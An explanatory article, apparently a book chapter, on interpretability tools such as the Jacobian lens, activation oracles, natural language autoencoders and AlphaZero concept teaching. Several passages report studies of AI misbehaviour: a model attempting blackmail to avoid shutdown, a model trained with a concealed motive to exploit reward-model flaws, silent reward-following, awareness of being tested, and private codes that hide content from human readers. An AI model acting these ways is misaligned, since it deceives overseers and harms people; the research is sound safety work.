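An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly. This assumes that every layer stores information in the same format as the final layer. Suppose a list has only two numbers, and in the final layer the first stands for "spider" and the second for "web". If an earlier layer reverses these roles, it represents "spider" as h = (0, 3), which the logit lens wrongly decodes as "web". If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J_ℓ is the matrix that swaps them. J_ℓ h is then (3, 0), so "spider" gets the highest score.

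The article *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a text that begins "the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" rank higher.

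A word on the list could still be a by-product, like the transistors that followed the brightness of the screen. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the words with interventions. The lens gives each token its own direction, the matching row of W_U J_ℓ. To replace "spider" with "ant", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and computed

c = V⁺h, then h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, and σ swaps them. Everything else in the activation stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered that the animal that spins webs has six legs instead of eight.

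Swaps of this kind produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "spider" worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers themselves, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some "8".

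### What the model loses without its J-space

Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. As *J-Space* explains, this means that most of the variation in the activations from one moment to the next lies outside the J-space, not that the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

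Two-step reasoning depends heavily on this small part. Gurnee and colleagues also represented the unspoken middle step by averaging activations over texts that implied it, and split each result into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended for 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder did so for 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space values fixed, the answer changed as intended only 6% of the time, so most of the remainder's effect had evidently passed through the J-space.

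The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing its ten most active directions from the activation at every token, over a range of layers. They spared words that the model was likely to say next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its speech. Sonnet 4.5 still judged the sentiment of a text, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes the altered model as still fluent, although suppression over more layers can also damage coherence.

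On mathematics problems, suppressing the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its working in a chain of thought than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think that the written steps hold what the J-space would otherwise have to hold. This would also explain why a chain of thought is most informative on hard problems, where the model can't do all the work within its layers.

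A model can use the same fact through the J-space for some tasks and outside it for others. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

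The lens can also reveal considerations that are missing from the output. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but when the researchers removed the directions for such words, it did so in 13. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar projection at each token of a chain of thought and trains a classifier on the results to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

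### Comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of looking for such a space from *global workspace theory*, an account of consciousness in the brain. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens unconsciously in specialised systems. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, where many of those systems can use it for speech, planning and reasoning.

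Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written with colleagues, they call the finding a landmark. They say a conscious machine would need to make selected information available for flexible use and to monitor its own states. They think the J-space clearly provides the first ability and shows early signs of the second.

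Dehaene and Naccache mainly doubted whether information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as it does in the brain. In a later test, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for two countries' names in varying proportions. Activations in the early layers changed gradually with the proportions, but from about a third of the way through the model they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also list remaining differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains a thought through feedback loops, which a standard language model lacks within a single pass through its layers. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

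Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study AI welfare, add that a system can have information available for reasoning and speech without having any experience. Nagel's question about the bat was about experience, and an interpreter can use the lens without answering it.

### Limits of the lens

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it works best for concepts that have a one-token name. A "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. A xeno-representation might appear as scattered words or not at all. The lens also doesn't show how the words are related, which was Chalmers's objection to lists of active concepts. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, avoid some of these problems, but their descriptions can include claims that the activations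 don't support.

Some of the lens's lists make no sense, and most lists from roughly the first third of the layers are noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or something the lens can't read. Interventions are unreliable too. When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

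In the commentary, Nanda and two junior researchers report a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced several results, some of them weakly, including the finding that the model can hold a concept in mind on request. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model is less capable. For two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so it is unclear whether the model used the middle step at all. Nanda is convinced that models have some internal working memory and that the lens shows it imperfectly. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. He is also wary of the blackmail result, because removing the directions for words such as "fake" may only stop the model from writing those words.

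The replication also showed that what tokens can reveal about a model's reasoning depends on its vocabulary. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does this mean?" tended to appear after ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The model normally explained the joke, but in one example, after the researchers pushed its activations away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. A model with an English vocabulary might go through the same process but have no single token that would reveal it.

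### Processing that a model can't report

Most of the variance lies outside the J-space, but it can still be interpretable. Line breaking, one of the best-understood examples of a model's internal workings, happens outside it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties in the J-space did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared. The model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

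The model was therefore using a count that it brought into the J-space only when asked. Yet Anthropic researchers had already found the curve that holds such a count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, without any report from the model. Sparse autoencoders also find many readable features outside the J-space, mostly to do with syntax and bookkeeping. Similarly, people can't feel how their brains detect the edge of a table, but neuroscientists have learned a great deal about it from recordings.

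Even when a model can report something, its explanation may be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used. They note that people also often make up explanations of their own mental processes.

Processing outside the J-space matters for safety because a model may no longer need the J-space for something it has practised enough. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become automatic in this way and might then not show up in either the chain of thought or the lens. They can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

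The lens may be less useful for models that reason in vectors. Nanda suspects that long training in this kind of reasoning could shift a model's representations away from directions that correspond to words. An interpreter would then have to work out what a vector does before looking for a name for it, as Pierucci and colleagues propose for xeno-representations.

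## Machines as interpreters of machines

At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 600 eight-hour days to check the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. Enough copies of an AI model could do the same work overnight, and Gao and colleagues suggested that people may need automated interpreters for work on this scale. Such interpreters would make up for people's limited time, memory and patience, but people would still have to understand the interpreters' accounts and would need some reason to believe them.

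### From labels to answers

The first automated interpreters wrote labels for neurons. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older model, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a description can score well by naming something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that responds to scoring a goal might be labelled "football", which would predict its activity well in football reports but fail on a report about hockey.

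An *activation oracle* answers questions instead of writing labels. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a copy of the model they wanted to study and trained it to accept that model's activations as part of its input. The prompt contains an ordinary question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after one of the oracle's early layers, the researchers add an activation v from the target model:

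h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that point. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so neither dominates the other. The oracle learned from about a million questions with known answers. Some were about instructions the target had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activations.

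Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracle on models with secrets, including twenty that played a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "moon" but never stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the prompt gave only the name of an invented person, and the oracle had to state facts that the target had learned about that person in training. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracle can't have found them just by recovering its text.

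The oracle's training did not teach it to express doubt, so it often answers when it is only guessing. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which the oracle used the tokens immediately before a model's answer to predict whether that answer would be A or B. The oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A round trip through text

A question can also mislead an oracle, because it suggests what a plausible answer would sound like. In May 2026 a team at Anthropic published a method that does without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. One becomes a *verbalizer*, which takes a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other becomes a *reconstructor*, which reads only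 those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Together they form a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. Training has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one.
2. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries when it receives the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
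3. The researchers put the summaries aside. The verbalizer describes new activations, the reconstructor rebuilds them, and the researchers measure the error.
4. The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbalizer learns by trial, becoming more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good reconstructions. A penalty stops its style from drifting too far from the summaries.

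If h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstruction, the error is

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where E stands for the average over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was usually about 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for the three Claude models in the study.

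A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Because the formula squares distances, the typical error is √0.3, or about 0.55, times the typical distance from the average. The rebuilt activation is therefore more than half as far off as a guess made without reading the text.

The part a description misses may also be the important part. Suppose an activation held just two independent numbers, one for the topic of the text, with variance 9, and one for whether the model was about to lie, with variance 1. A description of the topic alone would score 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and a description of the lie alone 0.1. In real models, the words that the Jacobian lens picks out account for at most a tenth of the variance, yet two-step reasoning depends heavily on them.

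*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a case where edits that matched a model's activations more closely reproduced less of the change in its output. The edits were meant to make the model behave as if it had received a different prompt. Edits trained to match the activations from that other prompt reproduced 20.4% of the change in output, while edits trained to match the output reproduced 47.8%.

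A high score doesn't require a description of the model's thinking. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that was given only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a natural language autoencoder that could use the activations of 12 tokens.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers usually test whether a description matters by intervening. Anthropic researchers already knew from attribution graphs that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represents "rabbit" before it begins the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6 and applied the verbalizer at the line break, and its output mentioned a rabbit several times.

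They then edited the text by hand, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference, Δ. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version compared his hunger to that of "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked in roughly half of the trials, and some of the other lines were odd or broken. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6 at all, perhaps because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer.

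The edit might have worked simply by making the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and applied the difference in the same way. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they pushed its activations in a random direction, even though the edit didn't include "odd" or any number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the edit acts much like a new line in the prompt. On that reading, the experiment shows that the state affects the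 choice, but not that the state is a belief. The effect was also fragile and didn't appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered an English question in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the prompt contained any obvious clue. Across five such conversations in five languages, the texts repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely any other. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

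In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so the auditors also measured how often this suspicion arose. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary use. It fell when researchers made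 the tests more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards thinking about tests.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. The experiments would come out the same whether that state is a belief about being tested or only a response to prompts that look artificial. The percentages are also useful only for comparisons. In a blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the verbalizer detected them, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

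A harder trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed this. AI agents investigated the model by talking to it and using various tools. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. Earlier work had located the motive at a particular layer, which helped the researchers choose where to train this NLA. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

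Some of these discoveries may not have needed an NLA. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four of the behaviours from Anthropic's case studies to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. The cause the NLA had pointed to was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour. In a real audit, someone still has to pick the right guess, and an NLA description that repeatedly mentions Russian could help.

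### Invented details

The verbalizer often writes things that are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about people or things in it 28%, and claims about details such as quotations 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were usually related to the text, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing any conclusion by another method.

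The reconstructor only weakly discourages falsehoods, even though a false description should make its reconstruction less accurate. Deleting true claims produced worse reconstructions on average than deleting false ones, but the differences were noisy.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic test on a small open model. In the first step of training, the researchers asked Claude for false statements about each text instead of sensible guesses. The resulting NLA started with a score of 0.33, against 0.61 for a normal one, but finished at 0.68 against 0.70, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA also did badly on plausibility. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% at the start. One explanation for the similar final scores is that even the false statements quoted the last words of the text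 correctly. An NLA trained with only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with those words, scored 0.67.

Training does remove material that doesn't help the reconstructor. When the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 rounds, because the sentence was the same for every activation and only took up space. A false statement that varies with the activation does help the reconstructor, so training doesn't push the verbalizer to drop it.

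Writing quality also declined steadily in all three of Anthropic's NLAs, since nothing in the training rewards good prose. In early experiments without the first two steps, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to make the descriptions more useful for auditing Qwen3-8B, an open model. They gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, which helped on most of their tests. Rewarding true claims throughout training reduced the number of false ones, but mainly by making the text vague. For instance, a description of a university's Korean language event became "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Using the reward for only the last 50 rounds made claims more accurate with little of this vagueness. They also found that training an NLA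 beyond the first 100 rounds kept improving its reconstructions but made its descriptions less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or which period it had assigned a book to.

### Private codes

The two halves of an NLA could also develop a code. The verbalizer might write about the weather whenever a text was about money. The reconstructor could decode this because the two were trained together, but a human reader could not.

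Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for codes by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor saw them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French lowered the score only a little, so the score can't depend much on exact wording or order. However, a code that uses false meanings could survive all three changes, because a false remark about the weather, for example, keeps its meaning when translated into French.

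Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in toy models where he knew the true content of every activation. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. To detect them, he gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor with no previous exposure to the first verbalizer's output. The first reconstructor had relied on 53 to 89% of the coded statements, but the second relied on only 8 to 23%. Both relied on the true statements.

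Dingeto also examined a released NLA for another small Qwen model. He changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions one at a time, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases in a control where he knew the activation held the information. Still, the score seems to depend mostly on a description's overall theme, which fits the pattern of descriptions getting themes right and details wrong.

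### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better training wouldn't remove the basic problem, because reconstruction rewards a text for identifying an activation, not for explaining it. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state is active on words such as "sorry", and that the model uses it to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the score might hardly change if the second were wrong or missing.

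A description can seem informative and still be of little help with prediction. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then asking whether the change would affect some behaviour of the model. The agent did no better with an NLA than with the conversation alone, and activation oracles and sparse autoencoders didn't help either. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as the agent. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but where the change did affect the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

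The test is demanding because a capable agent can often guess the answer from the conversation. A single activation may also hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Even so, predicting a system's behaviour under new conditions is a large part of understanding it in practice, and on this evidence an NLA helps little with such predictions.

### What the reader is left with

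Even if a machine interpreter works out how another model behaves, people may still not understand that behavior. In the best case, the interpreter puts its findings into terms people can use. When the auditors saw Russian mentioned in the NLA's descriptions of an English prompt, they learned enough to search the training data. Once they found the fault, they no longer needed the NLA to explain it.

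The interpreter may also simplify so much that its account becomes false. Pupils who learn that electrons circle the nucleus like planets can answer some questions about atoms correctly, but they can't tell which of their other answers will be wrong. Someone reading an NLA's descriptions may similarly learn that a model is thinking about Korean history but wrongly conclude that the passage it was reading named a particular chronicle. Describing every token of a 500-token answer at about 500 tokens each produces some 250,000 tokens of text, so the reader will probably need a summary, and another model will select which details to keep.

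A machine interpreter may be able to predict a model's behaviour without being able to tell people how. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and they became about as accurate as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training them to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour, but their confident, specific and often wrong claims misled strong ones. Someone can use such a predictor to get useful answers about one case after another, but unless she learns something from the answers that she can apply by herself, only the predictor has the practical understanding.

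Some information may be hard for any verbalizer to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe this trigger even when other tools can detect it.

### Checking an interpreter from outside

People can check the work of some interpreters without understanding the model themselves. For example, Karvonen and colleagues built an agent to collect their test cases. It looks for odd behaviour in a model, proposes a cause and runs 5 to 15 experiments, at a total cost of one or two dollars. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum, which adds its second input to a random whole number smaller than its first. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The agent proposed that the input names,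 "max" and "min", might be the cause. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one. Anyone can repeat that experiment and see that the names matter, without knowing what happens inside Gemma.

The same approach could work for descriptions of activations. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the clause that says what a state does and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the clause. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the clause implies. They also propose that NLAs report what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, and that the latter be treated as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

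Another method is to plant something in a model and see whether the interpreter finds it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the activations of an ordinary model from those of copies that play Taboo, and had an NLA describe the differences. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the copies. But planted secrets are probably easier to find than natural ones. The secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min".

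Dingeto suggests making the model easier to check. He trained small models so that simple probes could always read chosen facts from their activations. He then rewrote descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for lying, but a probe still separated true claims from false ones well (0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The method works only for facts chosen in advance.

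All of these checks are weaker if the interpreter has the same blind spots as the model or as whatever checks the interpreter. In Anthropic's study, the verbalizer and reconstructor were copies of the target model. Another Claude model wrote the summaries they first learned from, and a third judged whether their claims were true. If every Claude model tended to overlook some distinction, these checks might never reveal it. A second reconstructor exposes a code private to one verbalizer and its reconstructor, but it would miss an error that both reconstructors learned from the same summaries.

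Using a different company's model as the interpreter might help, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each model's behaviour was as easy for the other to predict as for the model itself. They found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings, although earlier studies disagree about this. Still, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

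A second interpreter adds more when its mistakes overlap less with those of the first. If two interpreters each miss 10% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same problems, the second adds nothing. Researchers could estimate the overlap by giving both interpreters the same models with planted secrets and counting the secrets that neither finds, though this would measure the overlap only for the kinds of secret that people know how to plant.

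## Teaching people what a machine has learned

An interpreter who lacks a concept still has to learn it, even if another model finds it for her. How hard this is depends partly on her. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with a good teacher. A concept within that range for one person may be beyond it for another. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore tried to teach concepts from a chess program to some of the people most likely to be able to learn them.

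### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows promising moves several steps ahead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that motivate a whole plan rather than describe a single position:

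1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. Whatever separates the two versions came late in training and is probably not simple.
2. For each position, take the line of play that the search chose and several that it rejected.
3. Find a direction v in the network's activations that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones:
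 minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero. (The inequality needs a margin, since v = 0 would otherwise satisfy it.)

Many of these directions represented ideas that players already know, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero could teach it to a weaker player, an earlier version of itself that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. The student trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. It had to learn more from this training than from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

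The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those for as many positions from human games. They kept a concept if directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector v more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept that passed is less typical of human games than of AlphaZero's, but some player may still have thought of it.

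The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all grandmasters and among the best players in the world. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, four per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The paper gives percentages without naming the players, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

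| Player | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Chance would produce a difference this large only a few times in a hundred if the puzzles were independent and equally hard. They may not have been, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied.

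The study also had no control group. The student network's progress had been compared with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions or solved both sets of puzzles without a lesson in between. The players may have learned something more general than the concepts, such as that the answer is often a move that looks wrong. That alone could have raised their scores, because "correct" meant the move AlphaZero chose. But the scores may also miss some of what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

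The players' comments are better evidence of understanding. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but without the pawn move the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained what the provoked pawn move changed and how White could attack it later. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

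Teaching failed with another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues think that grandmasters and AlphaZero give different weight to considerations such as space, material and the safety of the king. If so, part of what AlphaZero could teach players is when to ignore a familiar rule, though they may already know every idea involved.

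Choosing AlphaZero's move in a new position is a form of prediction, which is part of practical understanding. A player can do this without being able to explain why the move is good, just as people often use grammar correctly without knowing the rules. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt, says that the players' comments suggest some explicit understanding, but that it is hard to tell how complete that understanding was. It adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would want to be able to explain their methods to each other.

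### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Hewitt and colleagues, including Been Kim, who also co-wrote the chess study, propose that people and models share new words, or neologisms, for concepts that one side has and the other lacks. A name replaces a long description and can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful name is general enough to come up often and precise enough to be informative.

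A language model looks up each token in a table that gives it a starting list of numbers, called an *embedding*. To teach the model a word w, Hewitt and colleagues add a row to this table. They then write prompts x that contain the word, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and adjust the new embedding E_w to solve

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where the loss L is lower when the model favours y⁺ over y⁻. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the word.

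The first two experiments taught human concepts to Google's Gemma. When the researchers asked ordinary Gemma to "ensure" that an answer had, say, 600 to 1,000 words, it never met the length limits in the test. When they replaced "ensure" with a trained word, many more of its answers met the limits. The second trained word was a request for variety. In a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9, ordinary Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Random guessing gives a 69% chance after 10 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, the model's guesses became much more varied.

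A third experiment instead tried to capture what Gemma itself considers a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them. The highest-scoring answer became y⁺ and the lowest-scoring became y⁻. When someone asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients, although the training had never paired the word with "not". On average, Gemma scored the "extremely" good answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" good answers 3.2.

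This is some evidence that a new word can combine with old ones. But the discovery was modest, because a researcher could have learned that Gemma gives refusals low scores just by reading the scores. Nobody in these experiments learned a concept as unfamiliar as the ones from AlphaZero.

Hewitt and colleagues discuss the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can express any concept. They accept that this may be true but think people could not easily reason with such a description. Another objection is that an exact account of the mechanism would be better than a word. They answer that such an account would be too detailed to use, and give the worm's wiring diagram as an example of a complete map that did not bring understanding.

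A more serious difficulty is that a word can steer the model without meaning anything to the person who types it. The embedding is only a list of numbers, so the person has to work out its meaning from the model's answers. Later in 2025, Hewitt, Kim and others asked models to define their new words, then tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Some definitions steered the model as the word had. But the researchers also found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that affect a model much as the new word does, although people see no connection between them. A definition can therefore pass this test without teaching its reader anything.

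### Models as teachers

A set of puzzles can't respond to a pupil's confusion. The grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's move had a particular reply by Black in mind, and a teacher could have shown him how White answers it. For this reason, Schut and colleagues suggested letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero.

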